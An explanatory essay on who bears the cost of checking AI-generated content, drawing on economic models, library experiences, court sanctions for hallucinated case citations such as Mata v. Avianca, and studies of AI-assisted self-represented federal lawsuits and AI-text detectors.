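# Who pays to check AI output: courts, science, journalism and small businesses

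## Why checking can cost more than producing

A chatbot can write a reference to a nonexistent article, complete with author, journal and page numbers, in a second or two. If a student takes that reference to a library, the librarian needs much longer to check it, because failing to find an article doesn't prove that it never existed. In Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist", and one librarian there estimates that up to 15 percent of reference requests are AI-generated. Librarians in Michigan describe the same problem in WCMU's public radio report *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026).

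AI models can now produce a plausible court brief, research paper, news article or damage claim at almost no cost, but someone still has to find out whether it is true. Checking has also become cheap in some fields. In others, the work falls to a judge, an unpaid reviewer, an editor or a shop owner.

*Production cost*, also called generation cost, is what it costs to make one plausible item, such as a brief or a paper. *Checking cost*, or verification cost, is what it costs, in money or unpaid hours, to find out whether one item is true or sound. A *checking budget* is the most that a person or organization can or will spend on checking one item. A *fabrication* is content presented as fact that has no basis in reality, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A *hallucination* is a fabrication that an AI model produces when nobody asked it to invent anything. The student's reference is both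 a fabrication and a hallucination. The librarian's lost afternoon is an *externality*, a cost that one party's action puts on others who did not agree to it.

### Effort as a filter

Producing a convincing item used to take work, which kept many bad items out. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a plausible scientific paper "served as a rough filter", and that peer review, citation and journal prestige all relied on this filter without anyone planning it.

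If someone stands to gain $200 from getting a fabricated item through and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the attempt is worth $20 on average. If making the item look right takes $100 of work, the attempt loses money, and a calculating person won't bother. If it takes 50 cents, the expected return is forty times the cost. Fabrication is profitable when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the production cost. The same calculation applies to anyone who sends off a chatbot's draft without caring whether it is true.

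Suppose each check costs $15. If 90 of 100 items are genuine, checking them all costs $1,500, or about $17 per genuine item. If only 30 are genuine, the cost rises to $50 per genuine item, even though the checker's speed and pay haven't changed. If a genuine item is worth $40 to the checker, checking is worthwhile at $17 but not at $50. The checker must then either accept everything, including fabrications, or refuse all items from strangers and lose the 30 genuine ones.

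With a payoff of $200 and a production cost of 50 cents, better checking would restore the old deterrent only if it cut the chance of success below one in 400, and few checkers are that good. A penalty of about $22 on every failed attempt would have the same effect at the original one-in-ten odds, but only if the checker can find the person and collect.

The fall from 90 to 30 is invented, but there is decent evidence that effort worked as a filter until AI writing tools spread. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid by submitting a price and a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job posting and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before the tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job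 as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish.

To estimate the loss, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages made up for weaker hires. In this simulation, able workers who could no longer show their ability lost a good deal, while the employers who had relied on proposals to judge them did not.

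Employers also look for other signals when cover letters become less useful. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform to study what happened when it gave some workers an AI cover-letter tool. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it is hard on newcomers, who have no history. It may not help employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation on the platform and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

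Checkers also miss errors, and as fabrications become more common, the missed ones make up a larger share of accepted items. *Recall* is the share of real errors that a checker catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Suppose recall is 90% and there are no false alarms. If 90 of 100 items are honest, one fabrication slips through. If only 30 are honest, seven slip through, so nearly one accepted item in five is bad. The checker would then need recall of about 99.5% to bring the share of bad items back to its earlier level. At 90% recall, accepted fabrications outnumber accepted honest items once the honest share drops below about nine in 100.

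Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) derive the general version in *NOVA* and call it a contamination trap. They study AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep what a checker accepts and retrain on it. Good items become scarce in these systems because the easy ones have already been found, rather than because junk arrives, as in a court or a journal, but the same arithmetic applies.

### Three levels of checking

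"Checking" covers jobs of very different sizes. The smallest is establishing whether a source exists. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn scientific papers, describes a case in which a librarian named Waite had a colleague who could not find two references from an article on mental health after bowel surgery. Waite looked up the journal issues where they should have been and found completely different articles. Waite then searched for all 14 references and found that 12 did not exist. A journal issue has a fixed table of contents, so a checker can confirm that an article was never in it. An archive of unique records often has no equivalent list, which is why Falls had difficulty.

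The next level of checking is to confirm that a source contains what someone attributes to it. A real reference can still fail this test, and the checker has to get the source, which may be behind a paywall, and read it.

The third is whether the conclusion holds. Ma divides this work into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions (including unwritten ones), checking that the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the methods suit the question, and keeping track of the limitations. A reviewer can often form a first view of a paper's novelty or importance from the abstract and a figure, but judging its validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims, requires nearly all of these steps. Ma attributes much of the work to the form of the paper. An author starts with a rough structure of claims and supporting evidence,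 turns it into prose, and leaves every reader to reconstruct it. If an AI wrote the paper, that structure may never have existed.

Ma also points out that every checker repeats the work. If 500 readers each spend an hour finding out that a result does not hold, they spend 500 hours establishing one fact. *Shared checking*, done once by a common body or tool and used by many, would cut this to one hour plus the effort of telling people. That saving is the appeal of most institutions that try to spread the burden of checking.

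Software can now do some of this checking, at prices that make the imbalance seem less important than people usually suggest. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had AI models write false news articles and then had an AI agent with web search check them. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on the model that wrote the article, mostly because writing costs varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents an article, while checking costs stayed between about 15 and 22 cents. The 169 figure therefore mostly reflects how little the cheapest model cost. At about 18 cents each, a newspaper could pay to check every article it receives.

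Huang and colleagues rate checking effort on a five-step scale. The lowest step is a claim that a person can debunk within a minute, and the highest is several claims that need expert verification, some of which may be impossible to settle. Their agent could search only the public web, so it could not verify claims at the top of the scale. The price of eighteen cents therefore applies only to the lower levels, and it doesn't show how often an automatic checker is right.

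Running a cheap check before an expensive one can still lower the total cost. In the earlier example of 100 items, 30 of them honest, if a $1 test of whether each item's sources exist throws out 40 of the 70 fabrications, the $15 check has to cover only 60 items. The total is then $1,000, or about $33 for each honest item instead of $50. The saving shrinks if people who fabricate on purpose respond by citing real sources for things those sources do not say.

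### A model of what gets checked

The fullest attempt to put all this into one framework is *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2026 working paper by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu. It treats the spread of AI as a race between two costs.

The model orders every task in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate and gives each a number *i* between 0 and 1. Automating task *i* costs *i* / *K*, where *K* represents computing power together with the knowledge that machines can draw on. A firm automates the task when this cost falls below the human wage *w*. As *K* grows, firms automate more tasks, and in the limit they automate all of them.

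The second cost is the cost to verify, their term for checking cost:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the feedback delay (the time before anyone can tell whether a piece of work is right) and *S* is the checker's experience. For a programming error that the computer reports immediately, *t* is a few milliseconds. For an investment in a start-up, it is years. With a wage of $50 an hour, a delay of four hours and an experience of 1, a check costs $200. A checker with four times the experience at the same wage does it for $50. But experienced people charge more, and at $250 an hour the experienced checker's work costs $250, more than the novice's $200. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

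Oddly, the formula multiplies the wage by the whole delay, not by the hours of work. The reason given is that a checker who vouches for something stays liable until the truth comes out. That reasoning fits an auditor or a venture capitalist, but it poorly fits a librarian looking up a reference, who carries no liability and whose only cost is her time.

The verification budget *B* is the most that anyone will pay to check a task. A task counts as checkable when verifying it costs less than *B*. Tasks fall into four regimes, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are checkable. The numbers in the last column describe an invented economy of 100 tasks.

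| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | yes | yes | 40 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | yes | no | 30 |
| Human Artisan Zone | no | yes | 10 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | no | no | 20 |

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, here 40%. The *measurability gap* is the share that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, here 70 minus 50, or 20 points. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is an imperfect gauge, because artisan tasks, which people can afford to check but machines can't do cheaply, pull it down and can even make it negative. The danger comes from the 30 tasks in the runaway zone, which machines can do cheaply but people can't afford to check.

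If computing power grows without limit and nothing else changes, all 100 tasks become cheap to automate, but only 50 remain affordable to check. The runaway zone, meaning tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, grows from 30 to 50.

Then they let experience change too. People gain it through work or practice and lose it over time, so it settles at (hours of work + hours of practice) / rate of loss. If machines take over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn, the total hours fall. A drop from 30 hours of work a week to 10, with no practice to replace them, eventually reduces experience by two thirds and triples the cost of every check if wages stay the same. They call this the Missing Junior Loop.

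In the model, it makes sense for users to leave AI output unchecked because of an externality, meaning that other people bear some of the damage from errors. Suppose a firm's AI system produces a document with a one-in-fifty chance of an error that does $2,000 of damage. The expected damage is $40, so a $15 check that catches the error is worth buying. But if the firm expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, with the rest falling on clients or strangers, its expected loss is $4 and it skips the check. It would start checking once its share passed 37.5%.

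In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm chooses the budget that minimises its spending on checks plus the share of unchecked harm it must pay for. If that share falls to zero, the firm has no reason to spend more than the bare minimum. Checking also creates tools, precedents and know-how that other firms can use. This makes it partly a *public good*, which people can use without using it up and cannot easily be kept from using, so markets supply too little of it. Buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work also won't pay extra for checking, so careful sellers lose business to careless ones. Catalini and colleagues favour remedies based on liability rules and public funding.

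The model treats human checking time as the limiting factor. MIT Sloan's press office called that time "fixed by biology" in *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), but the paper is less rigid. In it, better monitoring tools shorten the delay and simulated practice raises experience, and both lower the cost of checking. The premise that checking stays expensive is also false for some kinds of work. Catalini and colleagues set apart a class of easy verification, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, where checking an answer costs far less than understanding how the machine found it. Avestimehr and colleagues likewise treat checking as near-perfect for AI systems that write proofs for the proof-checking program Lean.

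AI could do the rest of the checking at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker built like the producer shares its blind spots and tends to accept the same plausible mistakes. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is much greater than 1, without measuring it. The concern seems strongest at the third level of checking, where a model judging an argument relies on much the same training as the model that wrote it. It is weaker at the first level, where a program can look up a reference in a complete index without relying on a model's memory. Web searches, which bring in evidence from outside the model, made up about two thirds of the agent's cost in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

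The model is not calibrated on data. Its core takes wages and budgets as given, and the parts about liability and scarce experts are only sketched, with the formal treatment left to a later version. The gap widens because the model lets computing power grow without limit but not human experience. The model is therefore useful for sorting tasks and seeing which change would move a task from one zone to another, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the runaway zone is today.

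### Whose budget

Catalini and colleagues describe *B* as willingness to pay for safety, or as the value of the task, and expect it to be high where the person deploying the AI would lose a lot from a failure. They have firms in mind, but everyone else's budget depends on wealth as well as on what is at stake.

Two people each get a demand for an unpaid bill of $1,000, and each thinks there is an even chance that the bill is made up. A lawyer can settle the question in an hour for $300, and the check is worth $500 to each of them. The person with $5,000 in savings buys it, while the person with $80 has to guess whether to pay the bill. Based on the stakes alone, the second person has more reason to check, since losing $1,000 would hurt them more.

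Checking can also cost small organisations more per item. A checking tool priced at $6,000 a year costs 60 cents an item for an organisation that handles 10,000 items a year, and $300 an item for one that handles 20. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar among experts, who would cluster in a few firms rich enough to stand behind their verdicts and leave the open market with "best-effort automation". Time is limited much as money is, and a volunteer with one free evening a week for checking still has only one when the number of items doubles.

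## Invented case citations in court filings

It is clearer in court than in most fields who pays to check AI output, because a judge who catches a fabrication usually writes an order, which tends to record who found the problem and who has to pay. Lawyers in the United States and England argue from past decisions, and each citation gives the place where a decision is published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means volume 925 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, page 1339. Anyone with a legal database can check within a minute or so whether the case is there.

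### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. On March 1, 2023, his lawyers answered with a filing that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz wrote the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca reviewed it for style but did not read any of the cases.

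Avianca's lawyers checked the citations first. Two weeks later they told the court they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. Judge P. Kevin Castel writes in *Mata v. Avianca* that the court then ran its own search, also failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to hand over copies of nine decisions. LoDuca sent excerpts, some from decisions that did not exist, and Castel had to read those too.

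One invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Its docket number and its place in the *Federal Reporter* belonged to other cases. The text opened with a wrongful death, moved on to a man who could not board his flight, and broke off without a conclusion. It cited at least six other decisions that did not exist as cited, and the court had to look up each of them. Judge Castel asked the Eleventh Circuit about the case. According to his *Order to Show Cause* (2023), its clerk confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

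By then one invented citation had taken time from the opposing lawyers, a judge and the clerk of another court, and the fake cases went on to make work for others. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm mistakenly copied three of them into a brief and had to correct it. Castel attached *Varghese* to his opinion as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial legal databases, loaded its text with links to the other fake cases it cited, then replaced the text with an image within a few days.

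In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. The money went to the court, so it did not help cover Avianca's legal costs. Castel punished them for bad faith because they had stood by the cases after he questioned them in his orders. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

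Schwartz could easily have checked his citations, because he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and cited it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified, so he did not take the failed search as a sign that the case did not exist.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on such material. An opponent's accusation is not enough for inclusion. He also includes some rulings that discuss AI use without confirming it, which he describes as a judgment call. He finds cases through tips, targeted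 searches and automated extraction.

The list held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 and, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), 2,334 in late November 2026. In October the software vendor Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries out of 2,184, about two thirds, although Charlotin points out that American court records are also easier to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British list, reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

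All these numbers are minimum counts. A fabrication gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his correspondents comes across that decision. The list misses fabrications that judges ignore without comment, as well as those in lawsuits that settle before a judge mentions them.

Even so, the known cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 recorded American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. This ratio understates the problem, because many lawsuits end without anyone filing a legal argument that could contain a false citation. Still, Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

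Charlotin also sees the number of cases falling, which he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of the decline is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the list. The four figures total 1,390, which would leave 944 decisions from before 2026, but the list held only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole list, more than 200 older decisions were added late, and the counts for recent quarters will grow in the same way.

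The type of error is also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which judges of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Someone who only looks up the citation will find a real case and may not check further. A fall in the database's count could therefore mean that there are fewer fabrications or that they are harder to find, and the database can't show which.

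UNC Law Library counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026. About 60% involved a *self-represented litigant*, a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in American usage), and about 40% involved a lawyer. The split was similar in October 2025, when Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers.

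Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, also looked up the 129 law firms and offices behind those 114 cases. Of these, 65 were lawyers working alone and 51 had between two and 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. This does not prove that solo and small practices are more careless than large firms, because they make up much of the American profession. But their lawyers are the least likely to have a junior colleague, a librarian or an expensive database subscription to check a draft.

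### Who pays when somebody notices

In June 2025 a New York lawyer named Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company called Flycatcher had sued over trademarks. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found that the brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next.

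MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to tell the court. Feldman replied that he had given up a legal database because of its "prohibitive cost" and could not verify some of the citations. He then asked MacMull to run a check on the corrected draft. MacMull refused. He would have been checking Feldman's work a second time at his own client's expense. MacMull told the court himself after Feldman still had not done so.

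Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His written answer attributed a sentence to the *Mata* decision that does not appear there, and the court used Google to trace it to an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. In August he filed another brief with another nonexistent case, and MacMull caught that one too. At the hearing Feldman admitted that he had not checked the citations in his first brief himself. He had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he had not had time to go.

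On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on whether it had done what Flycatcher accused it of. American courts hold clients bound by what their lawyers do, so most of the penalty fell on a company that had trusted its lawyer to read the cases. Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees. In October a New York federal judge, evidently Failla, ordered Affable's lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

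If those lawyers charged $500 an hour, which is a guess, $39,000 pays for 78 hours. The order came sixteen months after MacMull's first email, and payment still has to follow. No one is billed for the time Failla spent on a hearing, several earlier orders and a 33-page opinion.

Other judges have complained about this, including Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations" (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The lawyer in front of her had cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied.

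Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued her former employers over pay, lost, and appealed. Her lawyer used AI to help draft the appeal and did not read the cases it cited. The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) found that 21 of the 23 quotations from past cases in his opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the false quotations. The brief quoted one decision as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it. The opposing lawyers did not notice the fabrications, and the judges had to open the decisions to discover them.

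The judges published the opinion as a warning to lawyers that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. They also fined Noland's lawyer $10,000, which went to the clerk of the court and not to the employers or their lawyer (Oncidi, 2025, *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*). Although the judges had found the appeal frivolous, they counted it against a fee award that the employers' side "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and seems to have learned of them only from the court's own order (opinion quoted on the University of Wisconsin–Madison law school blog, 2025).

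Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* concludes that checking the other side's citations is now a form of financial self-defence. This makes some sense, since the opposing lawyer is already paid to look for holes in the brief. But checking is expensive. If a proper check takes two hours at $300 an hour and one brief in 50 contains a fabrication, finding one costs $30,000. Fee awards tend to cover work on the bad brief, so clients pay for the 49 checks that find nothing. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), for example, describes an October 2025 ruling in which the judge awarded fees for dealing with the citation errors.

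### What a penalty has to be to work

A sanction moves the cost of checking back to the person who caused it only when somebody detects the error, tells the court, and gets an order that the offender can pay. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in late January 2026, 18 involved lawyers for a party and 30 involved self-represented litigants. Judges had ordered only two people in each group to pay, though some of the matters were still open, so the numbers may have risen since.

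A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour saves $1,500 by filing an AI draft without spending five hours reading the cases. If one unchecked draft in five contains a fabrication and half of those are caught, one skipped check in ten leads to a fine. Both figures are guesses, and the second is probably too high. At those rates, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $500 per skipped check, so skipping still saves money. The fine would have to reach $15,000 to cancel the saving.

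| Chance that a skipped check comes to light | Chance that the judge then orders payment | Amount | Average cost to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | $5,000 | $500 |
| 10% | 100% | $39,000 | $3,900 |
| 10% | 10% | $39,000 | $390 |
| 2% | 100% | $39,000 | $780 |

An award about the size of October's is more than enough deterrent if every lawyer who gets caught has to pay it. If only one in ten pays, roughly the rate among lawyers in the January entries, the average penalty per lawyer caught is $390, which deters less than a $5,000 penalty that is certain to be imposed. In the last row, AI models have improved until only one draft in 25 contains a fabrication. The lawyer then has even less reason to check, but each remaining fabrication costs the other side as much as before.

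This leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that a lawyer who gets caught has credibility "in tatters", though some still win because they were right on the merits. If that loss amounts to $20,000, it adds $2,000 to the average cost in the first row, and a lawyer who weighs these costs will read the cases. Some lawyers don't weigh them. Schwartz thought the chance of a made-up case was zero, and no penalty can deter someone who sees no risk. Feldman knew the risk by his second filing and carried on.

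The same fine also burdens some people much more than others. A $5,000 fine comes to $5 per lawyer in a firm of 1,000, while a lawyer working alone pays all of it. A self-represented litigant with $80 in savings cannot pay it and stands to lose at most $80, so the opponent who checked the citations recovers almost nothing.

Judges seem to take into account that people without lawyers may have little money. Of the 30 self-represented litigants in the January entries, 15 got a warning, and the only specified fine was $500. In a Florida case, a judge recommended no sanctions, partly because the plaintiff had no lawyer and had tried to correct the filing. Courts can still penalize a person without money by dismissing the case, and in one Texas lawsuit in the same batch, the recommendation was to dismiss the claim permanently. That is a heavy penalty if the claim was sound, and lawsuits by people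 without lawyers are becoming more common.

### What courts have tried since

In April 2025, New York magistrate judge Lee Dunst wrote that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. Judges have since imposed much larger ones. Bloomberg Government reports sanctions of $15,500 in Oregon and $59,500 in Illinois, where a firm and one of its partners had to pay the lawyers who found the fake citations. Another Oregon order, in March 2026, exceeded $100,000, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine before lawyers really took notice.

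Failla came to a similar view about Feldman. She wrote that neither her orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded him, that she had considered milder measures, and that ending the case was the only option left. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and awarded the other side up to $10,000 in costs.

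Judges disagree about whether to sanction lawyers for these errors. In November a Delaware magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 after the court found the false citations, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel whose majority responded to false quotations with a reminder to be careful. Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions because the errors had made the court's work harder.

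Some courts have tried to get filers to check their work before submitting it. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) collects the rules of individual New York judges, some of whom want lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the result. One lawyer quoted by heise online doubts that labelling AI use helps, because law firm software now has AI built in and nearly every document would carry a label. Florida's Supreme Court left AI out of its requirement. Since May 2026, filers there have had to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately.

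A certificate is easy to sign, however, and LoDuca had signed his filing under penalty of perjury. A few judges ask for something harder to fake. In January 2026 a federal judge in Montana ordered a self-represented litigant to file a hard copy of the source for every authority cited. An invented case has no source to print, and the court no longer has to look up the sources itself. In Georgia another judge required a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every filing that the lawyer had personally checked each citation and quotation, instead of imposing a recommended fine. The judge in the ruling that Barago describes let the defendant refile its motion without the false citations but barred it from replacing them, so that it could not use the other side's checking to improve its motion.

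The Montana order works even on a person with no money, though that person needs time, printing and access to the decisions. It covers only the first level of checking, so somebody on the other side still has to read the cases.

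## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer

Courts can fine lawyers for citing invented cases, but most filings don't cite any, and someone still has to read them. A federal court can't stop accepting lawsuits when too many arrive. Only Congress can create new judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. The federal courts are therefore a test of what happens when a document becomes easy to produce and the number of judges barely changes.

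Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log that record events such as motions, replies and orders. At least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases between 2005 and 2022, and the share had risen to 16.8% by 2025.

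| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

In 2025 the courts received about 31,170 more cases than in an average year before AI. Self-represented cases made up 59% of the increase, and the number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,167, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

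Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a 2026 University of Miami study of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

The growth is concentrated in cases with formulaic paperwork. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The half they call simple includes civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex half includes patents (3%) and product liability (4%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half but barely moved in the complex half. The federal courts publish a fill-in complaint form for about 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

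Shah and Levy explain this with a simple model in which people hire a lawyer when the lawyer is worth more to them than the price. Suppose a lawyer charges $4,000, improves the expected result by $3,000, and saves the client 50 hours of work that the client values at $30 an hour. The lawyer is worth $4,500, so the client hires one. If a chatbot cuts the work of filing alone to 20 hours, the lawyer is worth only $3,600, so the client files alone. Other people who would never have sued now find it worthwhile.

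### What the extra cases do to a court

It is hard to compare how long recent and old cases take, because many recent cases haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Cases filed ten years ago have all finished, and they took a year on average. Among cases filed nine months before the records end, only the six-month ones have finished, so the courts seem to have become twice as fast.

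Shah and Levy correct for this by following every case for the same amount of time. They drop any case filed less than 180 days before their records end, then look at what happened to each remaining case in its first 180 days. They therefore learn little about slow cases, though windows of 90, 270 and 365 days gave similar results for how long cases last.

Measured this way, self-represented cases take as long to finish as they did before the pandemic. But by the second quarter of 2025, they were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. This was partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5.

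If these rates are typical of the whole country, total entries in the first 180 days rose by about 43%. If judges and their staff worked the same hours as before, they had about 30% less time for each entry. They may have worked longer instead, but the records don't show which happened. Either way, the extra work has not yet led to visible delays.

### What AI-text detectors measure

Shah and Levy also checked the complaints for AI-written text using Pangram, a commercial detector. It estimates how closely a text resembles the writing of AI models. It doesn't check whether the text is true, so it should flag even a chatbot's accurate summary of a dispute.

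Cohen-Sasson built a detector simple enough to follow by hand. It scores each complaint on how little its sentences vary in length, how often it uses words that AI models favour, and how varied its vocabulary is, then flags those with a high average score. It also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counts only the increase over that earlier rate. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely and 4.3 among those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose. Commercial detectors are usually AI models themselves, trained on examples of human and machine writing. They return a score, and the user decides how high it must be to treat the text as AI-written.

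*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that one AI-text detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is especially hard to classify because its narrow vocabulary and stock phrases give a detector less information to use.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), a critical reply to Shah and Levy, lists other weaknesses of AI detectors. They have disproportionately flagged the writing of people who use English as a second language. In one study, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Texts that mix human and machine writing also cause errors. The evaluation that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not cover legal text.

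Shah and Levy used the AI detector Pangram to check 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in all. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from the first four years, when practically nobody was drafting complaints with AI, so that flag was almost certainly a false alarm. It then flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. False alarms can't explain that rise unless people who don't use AI have started to write like it.

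The test does not measure recall, the share of AI-written complaints that Pangram catches. The share of complaints Pangram flags equals recall times the true AI share, plus the false alarm rate times the share written without AI. The cited evaluation found recall of 96% or more. If recall is near that level here, 18% flagged means that about 19% of complaints contain AI text. If recall on edited legal prose is only 50%, the true figure is about 36%.

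A detector accurate enough to estimate the share of complaints written by AI can still be unfair to individuals. If 50 of 1,000 complaints are AI-written, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 45 of them, along with nine or ten of the other 950. More than one in six of the flagged complaints would not be AI-written.

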